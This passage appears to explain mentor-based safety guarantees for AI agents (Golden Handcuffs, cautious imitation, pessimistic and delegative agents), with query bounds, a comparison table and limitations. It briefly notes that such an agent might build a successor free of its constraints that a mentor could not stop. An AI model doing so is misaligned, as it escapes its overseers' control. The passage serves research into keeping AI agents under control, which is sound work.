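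Here the log-loss guarantee itself limits how often the agent has to ask for safety. Suppose the mixture gives probability p to a negative reward on the next step. Negative rewards never occur, so this adds at least p nats to the expected log-loss regret. All such probabilities together therefore add up to at most ln(1/w). The predicted value can only fall to −1 if the mixture gives negative rewards in the near future a probability of at least 1/M. For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, it follows that

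expected number of safety queries ≤ M · H · ln(1/w).

The agent uses its mentors during random stretches that take up about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, up to a logarithmic factor. This lets it do about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but about T^(2/3+ε) steps, for any ε > 0. For a million steps and a very small ε, the exceptions number on the order of 10,000.

The safety theorem says that the optimising policy never causes an event E before a mentor has done so, provided that

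M ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the Kolmogorov complexity of E in bits and C is a constant. With M this large, the programs that predict a reward of −M for ever once E has happened have enough weight to bring the predicted value down to −1. If M is 1,000 times larger than necessary, mentors must cause at least the first 36 occurrences.

Unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent, this one doesn't depend on the weight of the true environment and has no probability of failure. But each extra bit in the description of E doubles both the required M and the bound on queries. Ignoring C, the bound is about 700 million queries for a 20-bit event, a horizon of 100 steps and a prior weight of 1/1000.

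Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't be computed exactly and that it treats good and bad novelty alike. If curing a disease would be a simple, unprecedented event that no mentor can cause, the agent won't cause it either. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### What the mentor has to know

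| Method | What the mentor must do | Harm covered | Standard the agent is held to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Behave acceptably, following a policy on the imitator's list | Events the mentor would never cause | The mentor |
| Survival model (Plaut and colleagues) | Act safely, following a policy from a learnable class | Total chance of catastrophe | The mentor |
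| Delegative learning (Kosoy) | Avoid every trap and sometimes take the best action | Permanent loss of value | The best possible policy |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Never cause the event in question | First occurrence of a recognisable event | The mentor, eventually |
| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | Never cause the event in question | First occurrence of a simple event | The best of several mentors |

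None of these methods requires the mentor to explain a choice or to recognise danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter consider this an advantage over having a person watch the agent and intervene. A supervisor may not recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves.

The mentor needs to know a safe action in whatever situation the agent hands over. This is harder than acting safely from the start, because the agent's earlier actions may have led somewhere the mentor would never have gone. A careful driver who never skids may not know how to recover a skidding car. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their guarantee depends on mentors avoiding bad events even in situations that other policies created, and say this needs further study.

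### When no mentor can help

The theorems also assume that the mentor answers immediately. If nobody answers, the cautious imitator can only do nothing, which is harmless when it is processing payments but not when it is driving in traffic. Christiano raised a wider version of this problem in the 2021 debate. If many AI systems rely on the same method, an unusual event could make them all stop and wait at the same time.

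Sometimes the mentor answers but has no safe action to offer. Kosoy's conditions become very demanding if a disaster is already approaching, because every delay then loses value, so an advisor can avoid losing value only by responding perfectly. A variant of delegative learning relaxes the conditions by allowing the advisor to make some errors that lose value until the danger has passed.

In one example of this variant, only one sequence of n choices averts a catastrophe. The advisor can recognise the right sequence but would need about 2ⁿ steps to find it, and a catastrophe would almost certainly come first. The agent finds it in time with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows, if the risk per step falls quickly enough. But the agent still relies on the advisor to recognise the right sequence, and one of the agent's hypotheses must be true.

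These methods offer no protection if nobody can find or recognise a safe action. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use an AI system at all if there is no mentor whose actions are almost always safe.
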